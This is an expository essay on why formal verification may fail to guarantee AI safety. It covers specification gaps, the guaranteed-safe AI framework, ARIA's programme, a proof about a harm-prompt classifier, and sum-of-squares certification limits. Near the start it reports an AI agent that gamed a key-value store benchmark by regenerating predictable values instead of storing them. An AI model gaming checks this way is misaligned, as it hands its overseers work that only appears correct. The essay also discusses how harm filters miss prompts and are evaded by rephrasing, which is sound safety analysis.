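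According to a fourth view of the comparison, the main problem for deployed AI systems is certifying a claim other than the intended one, rather than lacking certificates for true claims. With polynomials, this mistake is easy to find by comparing two formulas. A formula defines a polynomial exactly, its variables range over a known set, and "nonnegative" has one meaning. But the claim "this system will not help cause serious harm" has no agreed formula. The system's inputs come from a changing world, and whether the claim is true depends partly on what users and other systems do with the outputs.

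The specification gap is the difference between the claim people care about and the formal claim a verifier receives.

### Valid proofs of the wrong claim

The simplest examples come from ordinary software. Suppose a program must sort a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a verifier can prove it. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

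*claimcheck* (2026) introduces a tool for finding such mismatches. In its tests on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, every example the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification. The tool has a language model describe the specification in plain English without seeing the original requirement, because a model that sees both can too easily read the requirement into the specification.

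*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test. The values in the benchmark were predictable, so the program regenerated them when asked instead of storing them.

Krentsel and colleagues trace this failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they write down. In this case, nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one, where values are unpredictable. A third gap, the evaluation gap, occurs when a test accepts a program that violates even the written requirements in the assumed environment. A sound proof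 closes the evaluation gap but not the other two.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed. One reason is that people often recognize unacceptable behaviour when they see it but cannot state the rule in advance. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes, however, that if the official requirement is already formal, such as a data schema, a proof may be able to show that the verifier's specification matches it. Safety requirements for physical systems with learned components are rarely formal. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), they are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations.

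### Dickson's argument

Andrew Dickson makes a broader case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which responds to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal and to a related framework called guaranteed safe AI. The argument has five premises:

1. Proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world.
2. Most of the AI threats that matter involve systems too complex to model precisely.
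3. Even a precise model would need data about starting conditions that nobody can collect.
4. AI will not remove these obstacles until it is so powerful that its help comes too late.
5. Someone who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them.

Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term.

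The first three premises concern models of the physical world. Dickson illustrates the first with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software, so eliminating every bug would still leave about 80% of the risk.

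For the second and third premises, Dickson considers a proof that a DNA sequence cannot harm people. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can affect it for years. Collecting the data would also be hard. In 2024 scientists at Google finished a map of about a millionth of a human brain that took up 1.4 petabytes.

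Dickson says less about specification, but better physics would not help with it. A proof that a chatbot never misinforms anyone would first require a decision about which cases count as misinformation. The chatbot's answer may end up in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

Almost none of the argument concerns proof itself. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with theorem proving, and expects modelling and specification to be the difficult parts. The fifth premise is about connecting a finished proof to the system it is meant to cover. For example, people who use a chatbot over the internet cannot see whether the model answering them is the one in the proof. Dickson's argument would therefore still apply if someone built a sound, complete and tractable verifier.

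### The guaranteed-safe framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to make the assumptions about the world part of the guarantee. Their framework has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

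Each component can be more or less ambitious. World models range from black-box simulators learned from data to models formally derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of what people might want. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

The guarantee holds only as far as the world model does. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, whatever happened before. If the verifier has proved that a system is safe for n steps relative to the model, then Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that it is safe in reality with probability at least

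(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. ε has to come from evidence about how well the model predicts the world, because the proof does not supply it. Evidence from ordinary use may be too optimistic, because an AI system that searches hard for good plans may favour those that look good only because the model is wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the framework, gives the main reply to Dickson's premises about physical models. It argues that a world model has to be sound but does not have to be precise. For instance, a model may leave the exact temperature unspecified as long as it correctly bounds it below 50 degrees, and it then needs less data about starting conditions. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check every protein the virus encodes against every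 protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would not require simulating a body.

A model of this kind works like a relaxation. A safety claim proved for the model also holds in reality, but the same check would reject some helpful gene therapies whose sequences are safe yet lack certificates. The certification gap therefore reappears inside the world model.

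The check also replaces the original claim with a narrower one. Even a valid proof that a sequence cannot enter human cells as a virus would not show that the sequence is harmless. In Dickson's example, someone inserts a harmful sequence into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

Defenders of the framework add a safeguard in case the world model is wrong. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. This helps only if the monitor detects the problem while a safe state is still reachable.

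Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators and outside experts can then challenge them. They also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous system only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every plan it might choose.

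The two sides disagree less about specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. They also warn that a measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking real harm once a system optimizes for it. The defence of the framework goes further and concedes that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable, and it recommends the framework for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. One commenter on the post asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation seems to need.

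### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this framework through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) set out the ambition behind it, which is to eventually build human-auditable models that capture both the physical and the social conditions for human flourishing. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

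ARIA changed the plan in late 2025. It had been about to choose a team to develop specialized AI for the programme, but Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. As Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant, so it ended the selection early and moved the £18 million set aside for this work into mathematical tools that any AI system could use.

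The programme's next director, Nora Ammann, published a new plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

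In the May plan, the programme's main products were still goals. They include a common language for world models and specifications, and an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce verified software and other systems. By September, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of the theory projects as closed and others as active, and the agency was still inviting proposals on cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027 and has not yet established whether a world model can support a strong guarantee about powerful AI in the physical world.

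Starting with cybersecurity makes sense because the specification gap is often narrower for software than for physical or social systems. There is also a precedent in an earlier US military research programme, where verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Dickson also recommends verifying code, so the two sides now agree on much of the near-term work. Ammann shares part of Dickson's diagnosis too. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and one branch of the current programme is developing ways for people to write and audit them.

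### A proved bound on a harm filter

A proof about a filter for harmful prompts can leave a lot open. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to flag harmful inputs to a language model. Each classifier turns a prompt into a list of numbers x and computes the score σ(w·x + b), where the weights w and the number b are learned in training and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

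The researchers collected the lists x for known harmful prompts and drew a box around them. They then asked whether the classifier flags every point in the box. Since σ is increasing, they only had to find the smallest value of w·x + b. If coordinate i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, this is

b + min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d).

In a small example with two coordinates, w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The smallest value of w·x + b is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, at the corner (1, 1), where the score is 0.82. If the threshold is 0.5, the classifier flags every point in the box. The running time of this method is proportional to the number of coordinates. The method is sound and complete, so there is no certification gap for claims of this form.

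Suppose a new harmful prompt produces the point (0, 2). Then w·x + b = −1.5 and the score is 0.18, so the classifier does not flag the prompt. The certificate is still valid because the point is outside the box, but enlarging the box to include the point would make the claim false.

New harmful prompts often fell outside the real boxes. For the classifier based on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, a box around 9,900 harmful prompts contained only 23% of the harmful prompts in a separate test set. The number of coordinates explains much of this. A new prompt from the same source has only about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the box along any one coordinate, but this model's lists have 4,096 coordinates. If these varied independently, about 56% of new prompts would fall outside the box along at least one of them.

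None of the boxes in the study could be certified, because each contained a point that the classifier would not flag. Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes, but they could not recover any prompts that produce them. At the worst corner of a box, every coordinate has its least favourable value at once, and there may be no prompt that produces this combination. Similarly, no input produced the point (1, 1) in the network of Mao and colleagues. The box for the Llama classifier misses most new harmful prompts and may also contain points that no prompt produces.

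Even if the boxes had passed, a proof would have supported only the first of the steps between the formula and real misuse:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The classifier flags every point in the box | A proof, if the box passes |
| Harmful prompts produce points in the box | A test on new prompts, with 23% inside for the Llama classifier |
| The dataset represents the harms that matter | The researchers' choice to study toxic language |
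| Flagging a prompt prevents the harm | Not part of the study |

A polite request for help making a pathogen may contain no toxic language. A user whose prompt is blocked can also rephrase it or try another system. *NLP Verification* (2024) reports a related problem with proofs about language models. A verified region can include sentences whose meaning differs from the intended one.

The same question arises for the tiny image changes that most robustness certificates cover. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found no real-world case in which an attacker had to keep changes to an image imperceptible. It also compared an undefended classifier with a defended one that resisted such attacks better but did worse on ordinary images. The defended classifier was the better choice only if attackers of exactly the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of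 the time.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends these certificates as a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical, and as a way to end the cycle in which new attacks defeat each new defence. This is compatible with the earlier criticism, because a minimal requirement can be worth proving even if it is not enough for safety. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that users may expect more from a "guaranteed" model than its certificate covers, which could create security risks.

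### Withheld certificates and misdirected ones

The sum-of-squares test is sound, but it cannot certify some nonnegative polynomials, such as Motzkin's. An evaluator using a similar test for AI systems might delay or reject a safe system, but would not certify a false claim.

A specification gap can cause the opposite mistake, a valid certificate for the wrong claim. The engineer with the mistyped sign had a correct proof, and so would someone who verified the sorting program that returns an empty list. Rechecking these proofs would not reveal the problem. To find it, someone has to compare the formal claim with what people wanted, for example by trying unusual cases or watching what happens after deployment.

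Better proof methods therefore do not close the specification gap. They may even make it more dangerous, because an AI agent that can quickly produce and verify many programs is more likely to find one that meets a flawed specification in an unintended way.

Closing the specification gap can make proofs harder to find. People usually repair a specification by adding requirements or covering more situations, and the stronger claim may be true but not provable with the available certificates. The certification gap therefore still matters to evaluators who have written down the right claim.

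## Whether true claims without certificates are typical or exceptional

Motzkin's polynomial and the networks behind the universal convex barrier prove that certification gaps exist, but not that an evaluator will encounter them often. How often depends on where the claims come from. For several kinds of random claim, mathematicians know how often certificates exist or have good evidence about it, and the frequency varies widely between kinds.

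### Most nonnegative polynomials in many variables

Blekherman (2003) proved in *There are Significantly More Nonnegative Polynomials than Sums of Squares* that nonnegative polynomials that are not sums of squares are not rare when there are many variables. The early examples had left this open because they were all fragile, meaning that a small change to the coefficients makes them negative somewhere. Even M + 1000 is fragile, because subtracting a tiny multiple of x⁶ makes it negative far out on the x-axis.

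The theorem concerns forms of even degree 2k in n variables. The nonnegative forms make up a cone, meaning that any positive multiple of a nonnegative form is also nonnegative. The sums of squares make up a smaller cone inside it. Both cones have infinite volume, so Blekherman compares the slices containing only forms whose average over the unit sphere is 1. Every nonnegative form except zero has a positive average, so we can rescale it to lie in the slice of nonnegative forms. Both slices are bounded and contain in their interiors the form (x₁² + … + xₙ²)ᵏ, which equals 1 everywhere on the sphere.

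The slices have D = (n + 2k − 1 choose 2k) − 1 dimensions. For forms of degree four in 100 variables, D is 4,421,274. With so many dimensions, a body that is 1% wider than another of the same shape has 1.01ᴰ times its volume, or about 10 to the power of 19,000. Blekherman therefore takes the D-th root of the volume ratio, which turns that number back into 1.01, and proves that

(volume of nonnegative slice / volume of sum-of-squares slice)^(1/D) ≥ c(k) · n^((k−1)/2),

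where c(k) is a positive number that depends only on the degree. In degree two, k is 1 and the bound does not grow, as it must not, because the two slices are then equal. In degree four it grows like √n, so four times as many variables double it. For every fixed degree of at least four, the share of nonnegative forms that are sums of squares tends to zero as n grows. Blekherman, in *Volumes of Nonnegative Polynomials, Sums of Squares and Powers of Linear Forms*, later proved upper bounds of the same order, so √n is the true rate for quartics.

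The rate comes from comparing how large t can get before r⁴ + t·f stops being nonnegative and before it stops being a sum of squares. Here r⁴ = (x₁² + … + xₙ²)², and f is a random quartic form with average 0 and mean square 1 on the sphere. The form r⁴ + t·f stays nonnegative until t times the minimum of f on the sphere reaches −1. The largest absolute value of f on the sphere is on average at most 2√(10n), so t can typically grow to the order of 1/√n. But r⁴ + t·f typically stops being a sum of squares once t is of the order of 1/n. Forms with t between these two sizes are typically nonnegative but have no certificate. When n is large, half the largest allowed t is still far above 1/n, and r⁴ + t·f with that t is at least 1/2 everywhere on the sphere. So most of these forms do not come close to being negative.

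The theorem's small constant limits its practical use. For quartics, c(2) is about 1/95,182, and since the ratio is always at least 1, the bound adds nothing until n passes about 9.06 billion. Rojas and Sethuraman (2013), in *Refined Asymptotics for Multigraded Sums of Squares*, calculate that the bound needs 36,238,786,561 variables to exceed 2. The polynomial description of an aircraft collision avoidance network in the study by Katz and colleagues has 305 variables, and at that size the theorem is consistent with almost any share. Rojas and Sethuraman add that for polynomials of degree six in two variables, which include M, nobody yet knew whether such examples were rare or plentiful.

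### Random polynomials with exact bounds

Two years before Blekherman's theorem, an experiment had suggested that sums of squares nearly always suffice. Parrilo and Sturmfels (2001), in *Minimizing Polynomial Functions*, looked for the minimum of polynomials of the form

x₁²ᵈ + … + xₙ²ᵈ + g,

where g is a polynomial of lower degree with random coefficients. For each one, they computed the sum-of-squares lower bound γ. The solver often also yields a point where the polynomial takes the value γ, which proves that γ is the true minimum. One polynomial of this shape is x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ − 4xyz + x + y + z, for which γ = −2.112913882 is exact. In tests with up to 15 variables, the bound was exact almost always. *Minimizing Polynomials via Sum of Squares over the Gradient Ideal* reports the same for this family in later tests with a second method.

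Both results can be right. The experiment stopped at 15 variables, and the theorem implies nothing for fewer than nine billion. The polynomials also came from very different distributions. A quartic in 15 variables has 3,876 coefficients, and 3,060 of them belong to terms of degree four. Parrilo and Sturmfels fixed those 3,060 and drew only the other 816 at random. Their polynomials therefore have zero volume in the set that Blekherman measured, and every one of them could be a sum of squares without contradicting the theorem.

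The fixed terms also help the method. The form x₁⁴ + … + xₙ⁴ remains a sum of squares after any small enough change to its coefficients. So for any g, adding a large enough constant makes the polynomial a sum of squares, and the method always returns some lower bound. This argument fails for M, whose highest-degree part, x⁴y² + x²y⁴, is zero along both axes, and the method returns no bound for it. But the two results cover different problem sizes, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the fixed terms and how much from the number of variables.

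### Random 3-SAT

Random logical formulas are a clearer test, because the truth is known for nearly all of them. Each clause of a random 3-SAT formula contains three variables chosen at random from n, each negated with probability 1/2. The density Δ is the number of clauses per variable.

A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. The expected number of assignments that satisfy every clause is therefore

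2ⁿ · (7/8)^(Δn),

which tends to zero once Δ is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, lowered this to 4.268 with a proof checked in Lean. Methods from physics predict that the change happens at about 4.267, and below 3.52 nearly all formulas are satisfiable.

At density 10, a random formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable, but this does not prove that any particular formula is. A refutation algorithm must certify most random formulas as unsatisfiable and must never certify a satisfiable one, however rare such formulas are. As *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) points out, the second requirement rules out an algorithm that always answers "unsatisfiable".

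The known polynomial-time algorithms for this task need about √n clauses per variable, ignoring smaller factors. With a million variables, formulas become unsatisfiable at about 4.3 million clauses, but these algorithms need around a billion. Certificates exist at somewhat lower densities than the algorithms need to find them. According to *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013), most random formulas with about n^1.4 clauses (about 250 million for a million variables) have a short, quickly checkable proof of unsatisfiability.

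Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no polynomial-time algorithm can strongly refute most random formulas at any constant density, however high. Strongly refuting a formula means proving that no assignment satisfies more than a share 1 − ε of its clauses, for some fixed ε > 0. In dense formulas, the best assignment satisfies only about 7/8 of the clauses.

This difficulty has been proved for sums of squares, and a single clause shows why. The clause "a or b or c" is satisfied whenever an odd number of the three variables are true (only a, only b, only c, or all three). If one of these four assignments is chosen with equal probability, any two of the variables look like independent coin tosses. A test that mostly uses pairs of variables cannot rule out that every clause is satisfied in this way.

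With more than n random clauses, there is almost never a real assignment that makes an odd number of literals true in every clause. Such an assignment would have to solve one linear equation modulo 2 per clause, and that many random equations usually have no solution. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, quickly detects this, but Grigoriev and Schoenebeck had proved that low-degree sums of squares do not. Gaussian elimination still does not refute the original formula, because a clause is also satisfied when exactly two of its literals are true.

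*Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP* (2017) gives the degree at which sums of squares still fail on random 3-SAT, which is of the order of

n / (Δ² log Δ).

At a constant density this is proportional to n, so the Gram matrix would need exponentially many rows. At density √n the expression drops to about 1, and efficient algorithms begin to work. For densities in between, *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold* (Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm, 2016) gives an algorithm that takes longer as the density falls. At density n^(1/4), for example, it takes about e^(√n) time, again ignoring smaller factors.

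Similar problems need not be equally hard. In quantum 3-SAT, each constraint acts on three quantum bits and forbids one direction in their eight-dimensional state space. *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm, based on sums of squares, that strongly refutes random instances at a constant density. It succeeds even though a single random constraint also has a solution in which every pair of bits looks completely random, which would suggest the same barrier. The algorithm uses pairs of constraints that share one bit. Unless the two constraints treat the shared bit in the same way, no state that looks random on every pair of bits can come close to satisfying both.

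### A random matrix with a known maximum

In random 3-SAT, finding the best assignment and proving a limit on how good it can be are both hard, at least near the threshold. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets, the two tasks differ in difficulty. The problem is to maximize xᵀWx over all vectors x whose entries are each 1/√n or −1/√n, where W is a symmetric n × n matrix of random Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n (2/n on the diagonal).

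For large n the maximum is almost always close to 1.5264. Giorgio Parisi predicted the formula for this value and Michel Talagrand proved it. If a widely believed conjecture in physics is true, a fast algorithm can also find an x whose value is as close to the maximum as one likes.

An upper bound is also easy to prove, but it is too high. Every allowed x has length 1, so xᵀWx is at most the largest eigenvalue of W, which is about 2. This eigenvalue is the maximum over all vectors of length 1, including those whose entries are not allowed. For instance, if W had rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), its largest eigenvalue would be 1, attained at x = (1, 0). But the allowed vectors have entries ±1/√2, so xᵀWx = x₁² − x₂² = 0 for all of them.

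The claim that xᵀWx ≤ 1.9 for every allowed x is therefore true for nearly every large random matrix, with a margin of about 0.37. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, argue that no polynomial-time method can prove it, or any other bound below 2. They hide a counterexample in a random W by rotating the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close to 2 so that some combination of them is an allowed vector. For that vector xᵀWx is close to 2, so the claim is now false, but the eigenvalues of the matrix have not changed. A sound method cannot certify the claim for the altered matrix, so if it cannot distinguish altered matrices from ordinary ones, it cannot certify the claim for ordinary ones either.

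Bandeira and colleagues showed that low-degree polynomials in the entries of the matrix cannot tell them apart. Their argument that the problem is hard also relies on a common but unproven belief that no other efficient test does better in problems like this one. For sums of squares specifically, Ghosh, Jeronimo and colleagues (2020) proved a bound without that assumption in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick via Planted Affine Planes*. They showed that for some constant δ > 0, even certificates of degree n^δ cannot improve on the bound of 2.

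An evaluator in this position could run the best available search, find nothing above 1.53, and correctly conclude that nothing above it exists, but still have no proof. The reason would not be that the claim is nearly false.

### Assumptions refuted in 2026

In 2026, researchers refuted several conjectures about what computers cannot do quickly, many of them with AI. One of these, the low-degree conjecture, bears directly on the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem. It was a precise form of the belief behind the result of Bandeira and colleagues. According to its polynomial-time version, if low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish a symmetric hidden structure from randomness, then no polynomial-time test can reliably do so once some random noise is added.

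Songtao Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved this with a family of random graphs. Any small set of possible edges in these graphs is distributed exactly like independent coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish the graphs from purely random ones. But a test that builds a matrix from the graph and computes its rank modulo 2 can do so in time proportional to n², even after a small share of the edges is replaced at random. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) notes that a version of the conjecture for longer running times had already been disproved in 2025.

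The counterexample does not provide a better certificate for random matrices, and the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues still holds because it does not depend on the conjecture. But the claim that no efficient method of any kind can certify a bound below 2 now has less support than in 2019.

The most famous hypothesis to be refuted was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) credits the refutation to OpenAI and Anthropic, which found it independently. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm found by one of the company's internal models. Its running time grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every constant c > 0. Sums of squares need exponential time on random formulas of constant density, so the new algorithm is faster on those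 formulas when n is large enough.

The new algorithm does not contradict Feige's hypothesis, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and Chan and Xu still called the hypothesis a central conjecture in October 2026. The algorithm also doesn't help with formulas of realistic size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type bring no gain for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

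### A family in which every claim has a certificate

In statistics, a large family of claims turned out to have no gap beyond a constant factor. Let X be a random vector in d dimensions with mean zero. It is subgaussian if, in every direction, large deviations are about as rare as for a Gaussian distribution, or rarer. It then follows that for every even m and every vector v, the average of (v·X)ᵐ is at most (C√m·‖v‖)ᵐ for some constant C. So the polynomial

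(C√m)ᵐ‖v‖ᵐ − average of (v·X)ᵐ

is nonnegative in v. Each such distribution gives a nonnegative polynomial of degree m in d variables, and Blekherman's theorem might suggest that when d is large, few of them are sums of squares.

In some cases one can write down the certificate. If the coordinates of X are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of (v·X)⁴ is 3‖v‖⁴ − 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴). Subtracting this from 3‖v‖⁴ leaves 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴), which is a sum of squares. Researchers knew how to find certificates for distributions with independent coordinates, and for some others, but many experts guessed that some subgaussian distributions had none.

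Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, proved that the polynomial is always a sum of squares if we replace C by a larger constant, which is the same for all dimensions, all even m and all subgaussian distributions. The proof uses a theorem of Talagrand's about the maximum of random processes and does not construct the squares, but for a fixed m, a semidefinite program can search for them in polynomial time.

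The result lets efficient algorithms guarantee a smaller error when they estimate a mean from data that an adversary has partly corrupted. If a fraction ε of the data is corrupted, the best earlier efficient methods for general subgaussian distributions had an error on the order of √ε, or 0.1 when ε is 1%. The certificates reduce this to the order of ε^(3/4), or about 0.03, and using higher moments reduces it further.

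The experts based their guess on another unproven assumption, the small set expansion hypothesis. If it holds, some distributions satisfy the required bounds up to any chosen order m but have no good certificate even for the bound on fourth powers. This is consistent with the subgaussian case, because a subgaussian distribution satisfies the bounds for every m. Whether the claim about fourth powers has a certificate can therefore depend on facts about the distribution that are not part of the claim.

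### Where trained networks come from

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to fit a set of data. The distribution of networks this produces has no accepted mathematical description, but it is certainly not uniform over all possible networks, since a network drawn uniformly would almost never classify anything correctly. Blekherman's theorem is therefore poor evidence about trained networks, even apart from its constant.

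However, some of the randomness seems to survive training, as in the structureless noise that Gross and colleagues could not bound tightly. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem is a simple model of this difficulty. Its best known efficient bound is 2/1.5264, or about 1.31, times the true maximum. This loss is modest for one matrix, but if a network lost the same factor at each of ten layers and the losses multiplied, the final bound would be about 15 times the true maximum. Measurements are needed to determine whether losses multiply like this in trained networks.

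The part of a network that training shaped has structure, but training rewards low error on the data, and it rewards ease of proof only if developers add that goal. A claim may therefore hold because of structure that a given certificate class cannot use. For example, Gaussian elimination finds contradictions in linear equations that low-degree sums of squares miss, and Songtao Mao's rank test finds a pattern that no low-degree polynomial can detect. Both methods are fast, but someone had to know what kind of structure to look for. Even if the no-coincidence conjecture is true and every surprising property of a network has an explanation, a verifier built on convex relaxations may be unable to express that explanation.

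The subgaussian case is the most hopeful model because one broad property of a distribution guarantees certificates for a family of claims, even for distributions that nobody has studied individually. A similar theorem for neural networks would need a property that training reliably produces and that developers can measure. The obvious candidate may be too weak, as the example of bounded fourth moments shows.

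How often an evaluator meets the gap also depends on how demanding the claims are. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem, true claims lack a known efficient certificate only when their limit is between about 1.53 and 2, and a claim with a limit of 3 is easy to prove. For subgaussian distributions, loosening the limit by a constant factor is always enough to make a claim efficiently certifiable, but for random quartic forms the necessary factor grows like √n. The factor of 1.5 to 5 that Salman and colleagues measured on small image classifiers looks more like a constant, but networks this small are not enough to determine whether it grows with size.

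## Whether such claims are unprovable or only expensive to prove

Motzkin's polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is not a sum of squares, but other methods easily prove that it is nonnegative. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that every true polynomial inequality over the real numbers has a proof, even if it has no sum-of-squares certificate.

### Tarski's theorem

Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for every real number" and "for some real number". It removes the variables one at a time. For example, x² + bx + c ≥ 0 holds for every real x exactly when b² ≤ 4c, which doesn't contain x. Once all the variables are gone, the algorithm checks the remaining statement by arithmetic.

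The same idea works on M. If y = 0, then M = 1. Otherwise, put u = x² and v = y², so that M becomes

vu² + v(v − 3)u + 1.

This quadratic must be nonnegative for every u ≥ 0. If v = 0 or v ≥ 3, no term is negative. If 0 < v < 3, the quadratic has its lowest point at a positive u, and it is nonnegative there exactly when v²(v − 3)² ≤ 4v. Dividing by v and rearranging gives (v − 1)²(v − 4) ≤ 0, which holds for every v ≤ 4. So M is nonnegative.

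A record of such steps is a proof, so every true inequality of this kind has a proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not apply, because it concerns the whole numbers, which no combination of polynomial inequalities over the reals can define. Claims about ReLU networks are also decidable, since polynomial inequalities can express max(x, 0). Activations such as tanh involve the exponential function, which Tarski's theorem does not cover. *Iterated Narrow Networks* notes that the decidability of exact claims about such networks depends on contested hypotheses. If the verifier only has to distinguish outputs within δ of the forbidden region from outputs more than 2δ away, the problem is decidable, and NP-complete even for networks with six units per layer.

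The obstacle is therefore cost. Bender, Kozhasov and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates for nonnegativity of multivariate integer polynomials under perturbations*, give an algorithm for polynomials with integer coefficients that are positive at the origin. It returns either a certificate of nonnegativity or a point where the polynomial is negative. The certificates rely on the fact that all partial derivatives are zero at a minimum. For M, with partial derivatives Mₓ and M_y, one such identity is

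M = (1 − x²y²)² + (1 − y²)(2x·Mₓ − y·M_y)/6.

Where M reaches its minimum, the last term is zero and M equals a square, so its lowest value cannot be negative. This argument doesn't apply to polynomials that have no minimum. For example, x² + (xy − 1)² gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it. Bender and colleagues first transform the polynomial so that it has a minimum.

The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree four in 305 variables, the guaranteed upper limit on the length of each number in the certificate is more than 10¹²²⁰ bits, though actual certificates may be far shorter.

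### How the degree grows as the margin shrinks

Artin's theorem promises a sum-of-squares multiplier for every nonnegative polynomial. The best general bound on the degrees involved is the tower of five exponentials proved by Lombardi, Perrucci and Roy (2014), in *An elementary recursive bound for effective Positivstellensatz and Hilbert 17-th problem*:

2^(2^(2^(d^(4^k)))),

where d is the degree and k the number of variables. For M, d is 6 and k is 2, so the innermost part is 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, and the bound is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 to the power of that number. The multiplier that M actually needs has degree two.

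On bounded sets, the degree bounds are much better and depend on the margin. Putinar's theorem guarantees a certificate for every polynomial f that is strictly positive on a suitably described bounded set K. In 2007, Jiawang Nie and Markus Schweighofer bounded the certificate's degree by an exponential function of a power of 1/ε, where the margin ε is the minimum of f on K after f is scaled to have size 1. Baldi and Mourrain (2021), in *On the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz and Moment Approximation*, improved this bound to a power of 1/ε. Later work lowered the exponent, and Heijmans-Kuryatnikova, Vera and Zuluaga (2026) reduced it to 2L in *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets*.

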